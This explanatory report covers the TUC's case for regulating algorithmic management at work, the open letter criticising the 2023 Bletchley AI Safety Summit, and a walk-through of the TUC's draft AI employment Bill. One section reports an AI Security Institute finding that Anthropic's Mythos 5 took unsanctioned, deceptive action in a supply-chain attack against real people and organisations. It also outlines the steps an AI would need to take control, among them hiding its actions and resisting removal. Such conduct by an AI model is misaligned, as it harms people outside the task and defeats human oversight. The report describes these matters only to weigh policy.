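# The UK Trades Union Congress on AI at work and the Bletchley summit's focus on frontier AI

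## The TUC's case for regulating AI at work, and the evidence for it

The Trades Union Congress (TUC) is the federation to which most large British trade unions belong. In 2019 its annual Congress considered how employers use artificial intelligence (AI) to hire, monitor, assess and dismiss people, and since 2021 the TUC has campaigned for new laws on this. In October 2023 it helped organise an open letter criticising the government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and in April 2024 it published a complete draft Bill. Most of the factual and legal case behind the letter and the Bill comes from three documents the TUC issued between November 2020 and March 2021: a report on workers' experience, a legal report and a manifesto.

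People belong to the TUC through their unions, which affiliate to it. The TUC's *Congress 2026 General Council Report* (2026) gives its membership as nearly five and a half million people in 47 unions; a few months earlier the TUC had put the figure at 5.3 million. The UK government's *Trade union membership, UK, 1995 to 2025* (2026) counted 6.6 million employees who belonged to any union, or 22.4% of all UK employees. More than three in four employees therefore belong to no union, though some of them work for employers that bargain with one. This limits how far the TUC can claim to speak for the workforce, and it matters for proposals that work through unions.

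The affiliated unions lead organising and bargaining in individual workplaces. The TUC coordinates them, trains their workplace representatives ("reps"), commissions research and lobbies ministers, but it cannot make laws or bind employers. Its record on the minimum wage gives a fair idea of its influence. The TUC's *General Council Report 2026* describes a campaign for £15 an hour for workers of every age, after which the government raised the main rate to £12.71 and kept lower rates for younger workers.

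### Algorithmic management

Algorithmic management is the use of software to do or support a manager's work, such as allocating shifts or scoring performance. In *Technology managing people* (2020), the TUC's report on workers' experience, one worker described how automated software had generated a review of their sickness absence. The software had not taken into account the explanations in doctors' notes, or that the employer had authorised some of the absences. Another worker took time off for a family emergency and then faced a capability review, the formal process for staff whose employer thinks they cannot do the job.

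The simplest such system takes in data (dates of absence), applies a rule (a limit on days absent over a set number of months) and produces an action (a letter calling the worker to a meeting). A manager reading the file might have discounted the authorised days, but the software had no step for doing so. Once the letter has gone out, the worker has to argue against it.

Nothing in that sequence requires machine learning. The TUC defined AI for its survey as computers carrying out tasks "you'd usually expect to be completed by a human", which includes a good deal of ordinary office software. The UK government's *Make Work Pay* (2026), a consultation on workplace monitoring, likewise notes that many monitoring systems run on simple rules without any AI. The distinction hardly matters to the worker with the doctor's note, but it does matter to anyone citing the TUC's figures as a measure of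 how far AI has spread.

### What workers told the TUC in 2020

The TUC drew on a literature review, two online questionnaires and a poll. Unions circulated the questionnaires to their own members from 14 July to 14 September 2020, and 940 workers and 118 union reps replied. Most were union members, and far more of the workers were in education than in any other sector. The TUC says that neither questionnaire's sample was representative. The research firm BritainThinks conducted the poll, surveying 2,133 workers in England and Wales between 31 July and 5 August. The TUC said at the launch that BritainThinks had weighted the results to match the working population by age, gender, socioeconomic grade, working hours and job security.

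In the members' survey, 22% reported technology that made or informed decisions about absence, 15% about ratings and 14% about the allocation of work. The figures were lower for more serious decisions. Technology starting a disciplinary process, or informing the decision to start one, was reported by 6%, and technology ending or withdrawing their work by 3%, or about 28 people if all 940 answered the question. *‘Technology managing people’*, a sympathetic review of the report by the labour lawyer Joe Atkinson, concluded that automated discipline and dismissal appeared to be largely confined to platform work, meaning jobs assigned through an app, such as delivery riding. The survey is weak evidence for that conclusion because it reached few platform workers, but it does suggest that automated discipline and dismissal were rare among unionised staff in schools, councils and hospitals.

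The survey and the poll can be roughly checked against each other where they covered similar ground. Automated scanning of CVs was at 17% in the survey and 7% in the poll. Screening of communications was at 27% in the survey, while monitoring of devices was at 20% in the poll. The poll figure was higher only for social media, at 10% against 8%. The questions differed, so these gaps are only indicative, but they are a reason to prefer the BritainThinks numbers where both exist.

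Respondents were less uniformly hostile to technology than the campaign built on their answers. 54% said they were comfortable with the current level of monitoring at their work, and 37% agreed that monitoring gave a fair record of what happens there. But only 28% were comfortable with technology making decisions about people, and 75% agreed that the law should require employers to consult workers and reach agreement with them before introducing any new form of monitoring.

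Some groups of workers may also be monitored more heavily than averages suggest. The TUC's *Written Evidence by the Trades Union Congress (HRW0055)*, a submission to Parliament, reports that 8% of Black, Asian and minority ethnic workers said devices recorded their exact movements at work, compared with 4% of white workers. Both shares are small, and differences in occupation could explain the gap even if no employer targeted workers by ethnicity.

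The testimony is the richest part of the 2020 report, but also the hardest to weigh. A rep for UNISON, the public service union, described software that timed each task against a set average, whether or not an average suited the task. Another rep reported that software had scored staff and chosen who would be made redundant, with no human intervention. Accounts like these show that a kind of harm is possible and how it happens, but not how common it is. The TUC printed them without the employer's records or reply. Some respondents said they were guessing. One suspected that a computer was forcing annual ratings into a bell curve, then added, "I have no proof of machine involvement though".

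Part of the TUC's complaint is that workers may not know which tools their employers use. When asked whether such tools might be in use at their workplace without their knowledge, 89% of those who answered said "yes" or "not sure". This supports the TUC's demand for disclosure, but it also means that surveys of workers, including the TUC's, cannot reliably count hidden systems.

### Where the lawyers found gaps

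The TUC commissioned two employment barristers, Robin Allen and Dee Masters, to assess existing law against what it had heard. Their report, *Technology Managing People* (2021), contains four case studies, 15 conclusions about the law and 17 recommendations.

Allen and Masters' first example is an employer that pays a social media platform to advertise a science and engineering job. The wording favours neither sex, but the platform's algorithm, which learns who is likely to pay attention, shows the advert to men 20% more often than to women. The example is based on published research on Facebook advertising across 191 countries. Under the Equality Act 2010, indirect discrimination occurs when someone applies a "provision, criterion or practice" to everybody, it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, and the person applying it cannot show that it is a proportionate means to a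 legitimate aim. Allen and Masters argue that an algorithm is such a practice and that its training data probably is too, but concede that no case had yet confirmed this. The employer's defence would probably fail, because it could have found good candidates without the skew by advertising on a specialist website.

So the law would favour the woman. But she never saw the advertisement, and nothing in the Act helps her find out that she missed it. Similarly, in the second case, a disabled man scores badly in an automated video interview and suspects that the software marked him down for his facial movements and voice, but he has no way to show it.

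Courts can apply such rules when they have the facts. On 31 December 2020 a court in Bologna ruled on the system that Deliveroo's Italian company used to rank riders for access to work. The system scored riders on reliability and treated all late cancellations the same, so riders who cancelled because they or their children were ill lost priority. The court found indirect discrimination. Allen and Masters cite the ruling because the British Act derives from similar European law.

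Their third case, a composite of experiences workers had described to the TUC, is about monitoring at home. The employer's tool logs hours, counts keystrokes, records social media use and takes a webcam photograph every ten minutes. The UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR) permits processing that is "necessary" for the employment contract. Allen and Masters think logging hours could pass that test and the photographs may well fail it. They cannot be sure, because there were few court decisions and no binding guidance for employers. An employee would have to go to court to find out.

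The table sets their main findings, as the law stood in 2021, beside the remedies that the TUC then adopted.

| Existing law | What Allen and Masters found wanting | The TUC's remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equality Act 2010 | Covers biased algorithms in principle, but victims cannot see the bias or tell which firm in the supply chain caused it | Employer must disprove discrimination in high-risk cases; every firm in the chain liable unless it took reasonable steps |
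| UK GDPR | No universal right to an explanation; key terms and exceptions unclear | Right to a personalised explanation; statutory guidance |
| Right to privacy (Article 8, European Convention on Human Rights) | Adequate in itself, but employers lack binding guidance | Statutory guidance |
| Unfair dismissal | Works as usual when software informs the decision, but only for employees with two years' service | Right to claim in an employment tribunal over harm from inaccurate data |
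| Collective bargaining law | Does not require bargaining over AI | Duty to consult unions before high-risk use |

The rows differ in how much new legislation they would require. Allen and Masters judged privacy law adequate and asked for guidance, and they thought the core protection against unfair dismissal was unaffected. The TUC warned of "huge gaps" in British law when it launched the legal report, but the barristers' own summary is milder. They called current laws "by no means completely ineffective" and then listed significant gaps. Their case is strongest on access to information, because the other rights are difficult to use without it. The case studies show how legal tests would apply to given facts and were not meant to measure how often those facts arise.

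### The manifesto

In March 2021 the TUC turned the recommendations into a political programme, sometimes word for word, in *Dignity at work and the AI revolution*, which opens with a set of values. Workers should have a say before an employer introduces AI to make important decisions about them. Technology should not discriminate or damage health, and work should not spill into home life. People should be able to understand how a decision about them was made, and there should still be some human contact in how it is communicated to them. Workers should also control data about themselves and have a right the TUC calls data reciprocity. If the employer may collect and analyse data on its staff, the staff may collect and combine workplace data too, for instance to support a pay claim.

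The proposals concentrate on "high-risk" uses of AI, for which the TUC wanted a statutory duty to consult unions, a right to human review of decisions, and a separate right to deal with a person face to face. Employers would keep a register of the systems they use, open to staff and job applicants, and would publish the data protection impact assessments that existing law already required for risky processing. Workers would also have a right to disconnect outside working hours.

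The text has two weaknesses. The first is that almost everything in it depends on the meaning of "high-risk", which the TUC wanted to define "as broadly as possible without inhibiting harmless uses", leaving the detail to later guidance for each sector. (The draft Bill of 2024 offers a legal definition.) The second is that the right to disconnect addresses a problem that phones and email created, since employers that use no AI can still call staff late at night.

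### Opinion in 2024, and the union surveys

The TUC polled again just before it launched the Bill. YouGov surveyed 2,324 adults on 4 and 5 April 2024 and put the questions about work only to the 1,451 who had a job. According to the TUC, 69% of these workers thought employers should have to consult staff before introducing new technologies such as AI. Opposition to using AI was higher for more serious decisions, rising from 71% for performance management and bonuses to 77% for hiring and 86% for firing. Sampling error for a group of that size is only two or three percentage points either way, too small to cast doubt on these majorities.

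These majorities express a preference, and most respondents probably opposed automated managers without ever having dealt with one. The questions, as the TUC reports them, also don't specify how much the software does. They cover both a program that dismisses people unaided and one that gives a manager a ranked list, and people may well feel differently about the two. A poll like this is good evidence that a consultation law would be popular, but it doesn't measure how much harm the law would prevent.

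Two years later, the TUC was still relying on older union data. *Make Work Pay*, its September 2026 reply to the government's consultation, cites a 2020 survey by the union Prospect of 7,500 members, more than 70% of whom had "no confidence" in how their employers involved them in decisions on technology. The sample is large and bears directly on whether employers consult workers. But it covers one union's members in the first year of the pandemic, when many employers were buying software in a hurry, and it predates the chatbots that most people now mean by AI. The sample's size does not fix these problems, nor would it correct the bias if dissatisfied members were more likely to respond.

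### How common is monitoring?

The best-known official figures on the prevalence of workplace monitoring come from the July 2026 consultation. The UK government cites a 2025 survey of managers in which one in three organisations actively monitored employees' digital activity, "up from 1 in 5 employers" in 2023 research by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator. It also notes that estimates since the pandemic range from 20% to 85%, and accepts that the true extent is unclear.

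"Up from" is too strong, because the two figures may not be comparable. The consultation describes the ICO's respondents as people who "suspected" monitoring at their workplace, which suggests that the ICO asked workers what they believed. The 2025 survey asked managers, who are better placed to know. Since many workers in the TUC's survey could not tell, asking managers instead of workers could raise the figure from a fifth to a third even if no employer changed its practice. One figure may also be a share of workers and the other a share of organisations, and these can differ widely because one large retailer employs as many people as thousands of small firms. And "digital activity" is narrower than monitoring in general, which can include door passes and cameras.

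Workers' own reports show no obvious rise in monitoring. In the 2020 BritainThinks poll, 20% said their employer monitored their devices, much the same as the ICO's one in five three years later, though the wording of these questions also varied. Monitoring may well have grown since 2020, as the government believes, but these two headline figures cannot show by how much. They also don't measure algorithmic management, since an employer can record keystrokes without using them to make decisions.

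### Replacement by AI

The TUC opened its 2020 report by setting aside job loss, arguing that automation in shops and factories already had plenty of attention while the automation of management had very little. The two problems need different remedies. If an insurer replaced forty claims handlers with a language model, the manifesto's rights to an explanation and to human review would not help them, because directors would have made the decision without software scoring or ranking anyone. The law on collective redundancy would help, because it already obliges employers to consult. The TUC later modelled the consultation requirements in its Bill on that law.

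The worries overlap in places. Software may choose which workers to make redundant, and a Communication Workers Union rep told the TUC in 2020 that intelligent systems were "deskilling contact centre workers and suppressing wages", which harms workers even if they keep their jobs. The issue has become urgent for performers. The TUC reports that an indicative ballot on AI protections by Equity, the actors' union, produced a 99% yes vote on a 75% turnout.

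The TUC has been restrained about AI's effect on the economy as a whole. Its general secretary, Paul Nowak, wrote in 2026 that AI was "already transforming" many industries and the jobs of millions, but this is far from a prediction of mass unemployment. In the economic chapter of its annual report, the TUC notes a loss of 210,000 payrolled employee jobs in the year to April 2026, around 0.7% of all employees. It blames the weak economy mainly on poor consumer demand after years of rising living costs and high interest rates, and does not mention AI. This explanation suits the TUC, which wants higher pay and cheaper borrowing, but the other figures in the chapter also give little sign that AI is replacing workers on a large scale. The employment rate held at about 75%, while unemployment rose by roughly half a percentage point and the share of people neither working nor looking for work fell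 by the same amount.

National totals still cannot rule out an effect from AI, because they would barely change if employers hired fewer juniors in a few occupations while others took people on. To isolate the effect, a researcher would compare jobs whose tasks current models can do with similar jobs whose tasks they cannot, before and after employers adopted the models. The researcher would start with recruitment, because a firm can stop hiring trainees without making anyone redundant, and so without any duty to consult a union.

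## Was the Bletchley summit a missed opportunity? The open letter and the replies to it

Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, convened the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. About 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society attended, according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). On 30 October, the TUC and two campaign groups had published an open letter to Sunak calling the event "a missed opportunity" because of its guest list and agenda.

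The summit focused on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) said that these models were developing fast and that their risks were hard to predict, which made an international conversation urgent. Four of the summit's five objectives dealt with understanding and managing these risks, and the fifth was to show how safe development would let people use AI for good. This scope excluded most algorithmic management, such as the absence software in the TUC's 2020 report.

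The letter objected in particular to talk of existential risk, the risk that something destroys humanity or permanently takes away its control of its future. Researchers who worry about this usually fear that people could use a model to make a weapon such as an engineered virus, or that a model could pursue aims its developers never intended and resist attempts to stop it. Most frontier risks are much smaller, such as a model helping a gang break into a hospital's network.

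### What the governments agreed

On the first day, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed a joint statement, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The governments addressed present harms first. They noted that AI was already used in housing, employment, health and justice, and affirmed "the necessity and urgency" of dealing with bias, privacy, explainability and human oversight. They also saw potential for frontier AI to cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through misuse or loss of control, and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

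The two halves differ in what the governments promised to do. They welcomed work already under way elsewhere on present harms, but set themselves an agenda on frontier risks: to build a shared scientific understanding, develop tests and policies, support an international research network and meet again in 2024. The word "employment" appears once, in the list of places where people already use AI, and there is nothing about workers or trade unions.

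### The letter

The TUC's partners were Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI, and Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation. More than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners signed the letter. According to the TUC, the union signatories included the American federation AFL-CIO and the European and international confederations, which represent tens of millions of workers. Amnesty International, Liberty and Privacy International also signed, as did consumer groups, Mozilla, academics, members of the House of Lords and the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of large technology companies. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*, Cantwell-Corn's announcement for Connected by Data, also names the Open Data Institute.

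The signatories wrote that people were feeling the harms of AI "in the here and now". Their examples were dismissal by algorithm, unfair profiling of loan applicants based on identity or postcode, authoritarian biometric surveillance, "discredited predictive policing" (software that forecasts crime or offenders), and a handful of big companies squeezing out small businesses and artists. Only the first is directly about employment, and few workers in the TUC's 2020 survey had reported it. The signatories asked for an "equal seat at the table" for the communities most exposed to harm, both at the summit and in the work after it, but did not ask the government to abandon frontier AI.

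The open letter made four testable claims. It said that the summit marginalised workers and civil society, that the agenda focused on speculation about remote risks, that the companies building the systems were shaping the rules, and that tackling present harms lays the foundations for managing future ones.

### Who was in the room

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a list of confirmed attendees dated the day after the letter, has 46 entries for academia and civil society, 40 for industry, 27 for foreign governments and seven for multilateral bodies. None is a trade union or a federation of unions. The United Nations is listed, but its agency for work, the International Labour Organization, has no entry of its own.

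Civil society as a whole was better represented. The guests included the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, and two of the letter's signatories, AI Now and Mozilla. Amba Kak, who runs AI Now, took part on both days and addressed government leaders and company executives on the second. But in *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*, Kak (2023) described herself as one of "woefully few civil society voices in the room". About half of the 46 entries are universities or other academic bodies, and several of the rest, such as the Centre for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute, work mainly on catastrophic risk.

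Matt Clifford, a leading figure in planning the summit, had said beforehand that the guest list would be short because Bletchley Park was small and the organisers wanted a tightly focused meeting (UKTN, *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’*, 2023). That is a fair answer to most of the letter's signatories, who could never all have fitted, but a poor one to the TUC. The letter was right about unions, because a government that found room for 40 industry bodies, including the trade association techUK, could have made room for one union federation. The Chair's Summary mentions wider conversations before the summit, including some that techUK and the Royal Society hosted, but taking part in those was not the same as attending the summit.

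South Korea held the next summit in May 2024. The UK government's list of participants, *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), repeats several names from Bletchley, including the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Future of Life Institute. France then made the future of work one of the themes of its summit in Paris in February 2025, and India called its meeting in Delhi in February 2026 the AI Impact Summit. Both choices moved the programme closer to the TUC's concerns, but they did not guarantee unions a place at the summits. Whether unions had a larger part in Paris or Delhi than at Bletchley depends on who attended and who spoke when governments and companies made their commitments.

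### Were the risks speculative?

Sunak had answered this complaint before the letter appeared. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, warned on 26 October that AI could make chemical and biological weapons easier to build, help terrorists and criminals, and in "the most unlikely but extreme cases" escape human control completely. He said people need not be "losing sleep" over this last danger, and that some experts thought it would never happen. But he argued that the consequences would be so serious that leaders had a responsibility to act, however unlikely it was, particularly when many of the developers were giving the same warning.

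People think about insurance this way. If an event had a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people, the expected loss would be eight million lives, which would easily justify a two-day meeting. That probability is invented for the example, and nobody has a reliable one. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on public risk assessment, makes the same point in its title: the bigger the possible disaster, the lower the bar for taking it seriously.

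Anyone can multiply an enormous loss by a made-up probability and get an alarming number, so the argument needs some reason to think the event could happen. Researchers who put frontier risk first offer a chain of reasoning that goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good in 1965 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2014. In this reasoning, AI becomes good enough at AI research to improve itself, the improvements compound until it far exceeds human ability, and its aims turn out to conflict with human ones when nobody can correct it any longer. These researchers also argue that the safety work has to come first and may take years, because an employer can withdraw a biased hiring tool and do better next time, but nobody gets a second attempt after losing control for good.

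El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, questions each link in this chain. That is a sensible approach, because the chain can be no more likely than its least likely link. But he was writing in November 2025, and the evidence on what models can do has changed a good deal since.

Much of that evidence comes from the AI Security Institute, which grew out of the £100 million taskforce that Sunak described in his speech. He announced it as the AI Safety Institute, and it took its present name in 2025 along with what the institute calls a "more focused remit". The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes its hardest hacking test so far. Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated company network that a model has to break into without human help. Unlike an earlier range, it has no weak route left for models to find, and its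 designers followed many of the defensive practices a careful company would use.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that ran to completion, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. No model had completed the institute's small, weakly defended network until April.

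The test conditions favoured the models. The testers had switched off OpenAI's cyber safeguards, so the result does not show what the public could do with the released version. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the network was smaller than most companies' networks, that no security team was watching it, and that a setup error gave the models more access at the start than the testers intended. Even so, the institute thinks the models can probably do more than the result shows.

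In 2023 the governments at Bletchley named cybersecurity as a particular concern, while the open letter described the summit's agenda as speculation about remote risks. Within about three years, the governments turned out to be right about cybersecurity.

To pose an existential risk by taking control from humanity, a model would have to break into defended systems, pursue aims nobody gave it, hide what it was doing, withstand attempts to remove it, and do irreversible damage. Zero Energy measured only part of the first requirement. The testers gave the models the goal of attacking a single imaginary company, and nobody was trying to catch them. But after this result, people can't assume that a well-built network would stop such a model by itself.

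There is now some evidence about unintended aims as well. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* records that during a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AI agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they rely on. The institute said it had never before seen risks of autonomy and deception emerge so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. It added that it had deliberately allowed internet access, so the model had not escaped from a sealed environment. The incident shows that such behaviour is possible, but a single case under unusual conditions is little evidence of how often it happens.

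It was therefore fair in 2023 to call superintelligence "speculation", as Sunak partly conceded, but the word was too sweeping for the rest of the agenda.

### The companies and the rules

The summit made no binding rules. Its main practical result was an agreement on 2 November that the participating companies would support independent testing of their next models. Sunak's stated reason was that developers should not be "marking their own homework", which suggests that the government had not ceded control to them.

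Even so, the tests depended on the companies' consent. Sunak had said in the same speech that Britain would not "rush to regulate", because nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. Seven developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had published their own safety policies the week before the summit. Kak said the testing agreement would be "fragile" until lawmakers wrote it into national law, and she wanted enforceable consequences when a test uncovered harm. Several participants suggested that the voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal basis. According to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023), half of the 40 industry bodies had their headquarters in the United States, which would complicate enforcement by any British regulator.

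The recent hacking tests illustrate the bargain. Constantin reports that the institute examined a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026. OpenAI published its own safety assessment of the model on 17 November. British officials had access to a leading American model before the public did, which few people would have expected in early 2023. But according to the Chair's Summary, the agreement gave them no power to hold a model back. The letter's complaint was substantially fair, because although the companies did not write the law at Bletchley, they kept a veto over the arrangements that stood in for it.

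### Does one worry crowd out the other?

The letter implies that time spent on extinction risk takes time away from workers. Many critics said so more bluntly that year, including *Nature*, whose editorial urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". The official reply, in the Chair's Summary, is that work on frontier risks is "not mutually exclusive" with work on existing harms. *Big Bang, Low Bar* goes further and recommends a joined-up approach to both.

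The best direct test is Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In survey experiments with 10,800 participants, reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) similarly finds that attention to immediate concerns held up, and in some cases grew, while discussion of existential risk spread. The blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as settling the question.

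A person can worry about two things at once without neglecting either, but a summit has limited seats and ministers have limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulatory attention, which were the subject of the letter's complaint. Sunak had promised that the new institute would explore "all the risks", from bias and misinformation to the most extreme. No title in the institute's list of work up to October 2026 concerns software that manages people. The item closest to the TUC's subject is a pilot study of how much AI raises productivity in common tasks. This may be reasonable specialisation, since experts in hacking and biology are not an obvious choice to inspect shift rotas, but it means that the institute that came out of Bletchley has not taken up the letter's agenda.

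However, the government would probably not have regulated AI at work even without the summit's focus on frontier AI. Ministers had ignored the main demands of the TUC's 2021 manifesto for two years before Sunak began talking about the risk of human extinction from AI, and his presumption against regulation covered ordinary employers as well as frontier developers.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation, and that concern rises when campaigners talk about more immediate harms such as job disruption. If they are right, people who want strict rules for frontier developers have a practical reason to work with unions.

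### Would workplace rules prepare for later dangers?

The letter's boldest claim is that dealing with present harms "will lay the foundations for managing future risks". If this were true in general, the dispute over priorities would largely disappear, because protecting workers now would also be the way to protect everyone later. The signatories gave no argument for it, but two are worth considering.

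To enforce rules on algorithmic management, a country needs inspectors who can read a technical assessment, employers who keep records of their systems, courts that have worked out who is liable when a supplier's software fails, and staff who can object without risking their jobs. Suppose a water company lets an AI agent schedule its repair crews and later lets it run the pumps. If engineers already have the right to see how the agent makes decisions and to overrule it, they will find it much easier to insist on the same right for the pumps. Workplace rules would help most with this gradual loss of control, in which organisations hand over one decision after another until taking them back is impractical.

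The other argument is that today's AI can worsen dangers that have other causes. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) suggests plausible pathways from existing systems to recognised sources of existential risk. For example, a society divided by surveillance and misinformation may cope worse with a pandemic or a nuclear crisis. These pathways are possibilities whose effects have not been measured, and they fit some of the letter's examples better than others. Market concentration fits well, since Kak warned at the summit that reliance on a few companies creates single points of failure. Dismissal by algorithm can be disastrous for the worker, but it is hard to link to existential risk.

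Kak closed that gap by using the word "existential" differently. She cited US Vice President Kamala Harris, who had said that the risk is existential for an elderly person denied healthcare, or for someone in prison because of faulty facial recognition. This is powerful as a moral claim about whose suffering counts, but it does not show that fixing those wrongs would prevent a catastrophe for humanity, which the letter's claim about foundations requires.

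Several of the dangers on the Bletchley agenda, such as someone using a model to design a pathogen or break into a network, lie wholly outside employment law because they involve no decision about staff. A model can also misbehave in testing, before any ordinary employer has bought it, as Mythos 5 did. Even inside an AI company, the TUC's proposals would apply to software that rates the engineers but not to a model that writes the code for its successor, unless the model's output also fed into decisions about staff.

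Employment remedies also tend to come after the harm. A tribunal can compensate a worker wrongly dismissed by software, and the employer can then correct the software, but this only works if people survive the first mistake. For an engineered pandemic or a model that evades its developers' control, governments would need rules that bind developers, such as compulsory testing before release, protection against model theft, and a power to stop deployment. Those rules would do equally little to help a delivery rider find out why an app had cut their hours.

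## Applying the TUC's draft Bill to one workplace

Robin Allen and Dee Masters, the barristers who wrote the TUC's 2021 legal report, drafted the Bill with colleagues at Cloisters chambers. Cambridge University's Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy helped run the project. A special advisory committee that included unions, MPs, the trade association techUK and the human resources institute CIPD commented on successive drafts at three meetings, but the TUC's *The AI Bill project* describes the policy as the TUC's own.

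This example assumes that the Bill is in force. A retailer has 400 staff and a recognised union, meaning one it has accepted as their bargaining partner. It has bought software that scores shop workers' performance, and from 1 March 2027 its managers will use the scores when they decide whom to dismiss. *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Employment Rights) Bill* (Allen and Masters, 2024) includes explanatory notes with short examples of this kind. The notes would not be law, but they help to settle several points where the Bill's text is unclear.

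### Before the scores count

Most of the duties apply only to high-risk decisions, so the retailer has to work out whether it is making any. Clause 5 covers any decision about staff that AI takes or supports, so having a manager sign every dismissal letter makes no difference. Under clause 6, a decision is high-risk if it could have legal or similarly significant effects on a worker, employee or jobseeker. Schedule 2 lists activities that count as high-risk unless the employer proves otherwise. These include performance assessment, capability reviews, discipline and termination, so the list plainly covers the retailer's scores.

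Assessing somebody's performance is on the list of high-risk decisions in its own right. If the retailer switched the software on in January to build up some scores before relying on them, the high-risk decisions would arguably start then, and every deadline would come earlier. The dates below assume that scoring also begins on 1 March.

Other employers may find it harder to tell whether they are using AI. Clause 3 takes its definition from the OECD and requires a system that "infers" from its input how to generate an output. The notes exclude simple automation such as filtering a spreadsheet, but they include absence software that automatically triggers each stage of a management process. Such software can run on a fixed limit of days absent, which requires no inference. An employer could argue that the Bill doesn't cover this software, in which case the Bill might not help the worker with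 the doctor's note in the TUC's 2020 report.

After deciding that the Bill applies, the retailer writes a Workplace AI Risk Assessment, or WAIRA (clause 14). In it, the retailer describes the software, its supply chain, its purpose and logic, and the data it uses. The retailer also explains how personal data will affect decisions and how it will check accuracy. It then assesses the risks to staff under equality, human rights, data protection and safety law, and states what it will do about them.

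Clause 15 requires the retailer to share the WAIRA with staff, listen to their concerns and discuss how to remove any problems. It must have taken those concerns into account at least a month before the first high-risk decision, so all of this has to be finished by 1 February, and the WAIRA itself probably has to be ready around the new year. Under clause 39, the retailer only needs to have started consulting the union by 1 February. It has to consult "with a view to reaching agreement", but the union has no veto, so the retailer can go ahead on 1 March even if the union still objects.

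| Date | Step | Clause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By 1 February 2027 | Retailer has completed the WAIRA and taken staff concerns into account | 14, 15 |
| By 1 February | Retailer has begun consulting the union | 39 |
| 1 March | Managers start to use the scores | |
| 10 May | Retailer dismisses a shop worker | |
| By 1 June | Retailer enters the software in its register | 16 |
| By 10 August | She asks for an explanation | 17 |
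| By 10 November | She asks for human reconsideration | 18 |
| By 1 March 2028 at the latest | Retailer repeats the WAIRA and both consultations | 14, 15, 39 |

### Once the software is running

The register, which staff and jobseekers can read, lists each AI system that the employer uses for high-risk decisions, with its purpose, the type of data and the date of any WAIRA. But the retailer has three months to make the entry, so it could dismiss someone in May based on software that is not yet in the register. Existing staff would at least have seen the WAIRA. A job applicant whom a similar tool rejected in April would have seen neither the register entry nor the WAIRA, since clause 15 doesn't cover applicants.

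Later WAIRAs have to cover what the software has done, including its effects on groups that the Equality Act protects, its errors, and how often a human reviewer changed a decision. In one example from the notes, a warehouse uses AI to flag unsafe behaviour. After a year, a manager checks a tenth of the alerts against CCTV and records how many were false and whether some groups received more false alerts than others. The retailer could do much the same with a sample of scores.

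The union can also run its own checks, because Clause 38 entitles it to the data about its members that the retailer uses, or plans to use, for AI decisions. The retailer has two months to hand over up to a year's data, anonymised unless the members agree otherwise in writing, and any member can opt out. If the records still show sex and working hours, the union could compare the scores of part-timers and full-timers, which no single worker could do. The clause would write the manifesto's "data reciprocity" into law. Enforcement would be slow, because a tribunal would first recommend that the retailer comply, and could award compensation only if the retailer culpably failed to.

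### The dismissal

On 10 May the retailer dismisses a woman who joined in January. She worked part-time and suspects that the software marks down part-timers, most of whom are women.

She has three months from learning of the decision to ask for a written explanation, and six months to ask for a person to reconsider it. The retailer normally has 28 days to respond to each request. The reviewer must have suitable training, be able to discuss the facts with her, and have the power to change the outcome.

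She should ask for the explanation first. Under clause 17(5)(b), the right to an explanation ends once the employer has reconsidered the decision, so a worker who goes straight to reconsideration may never learn how the software scored her. If she asks for the explanation on 12 May, it is due by 9 June. If she then asks for reconsideration on 10 June, the answer is due by 8 July. The Bill does not suspend the dismissal while she waits, so by then she will have been out of work for two months.

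Clause 36 is a partial remedy. It extends interim relief, an emergency order that can keep an employee on the payroll until the full hearing. But under existing law she would have to apply within seven days after dismissal, by 17 May, which is more than three weeks before the retailer had to explain its decision. She would then have to persuade a tribunal that she was likely to win.

### At the employment tribunal

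If the retailer skipped the WAIRA, the staff consultation or the register, or ignored her requests, she can complain under clause 19 within six months of the failure. The retailer must then show that it complied. Allen and Masters point out that each side in a tribunal ordinarily pays its own costs, so she would not usually have to pay the retailer's legal bill if she lost.

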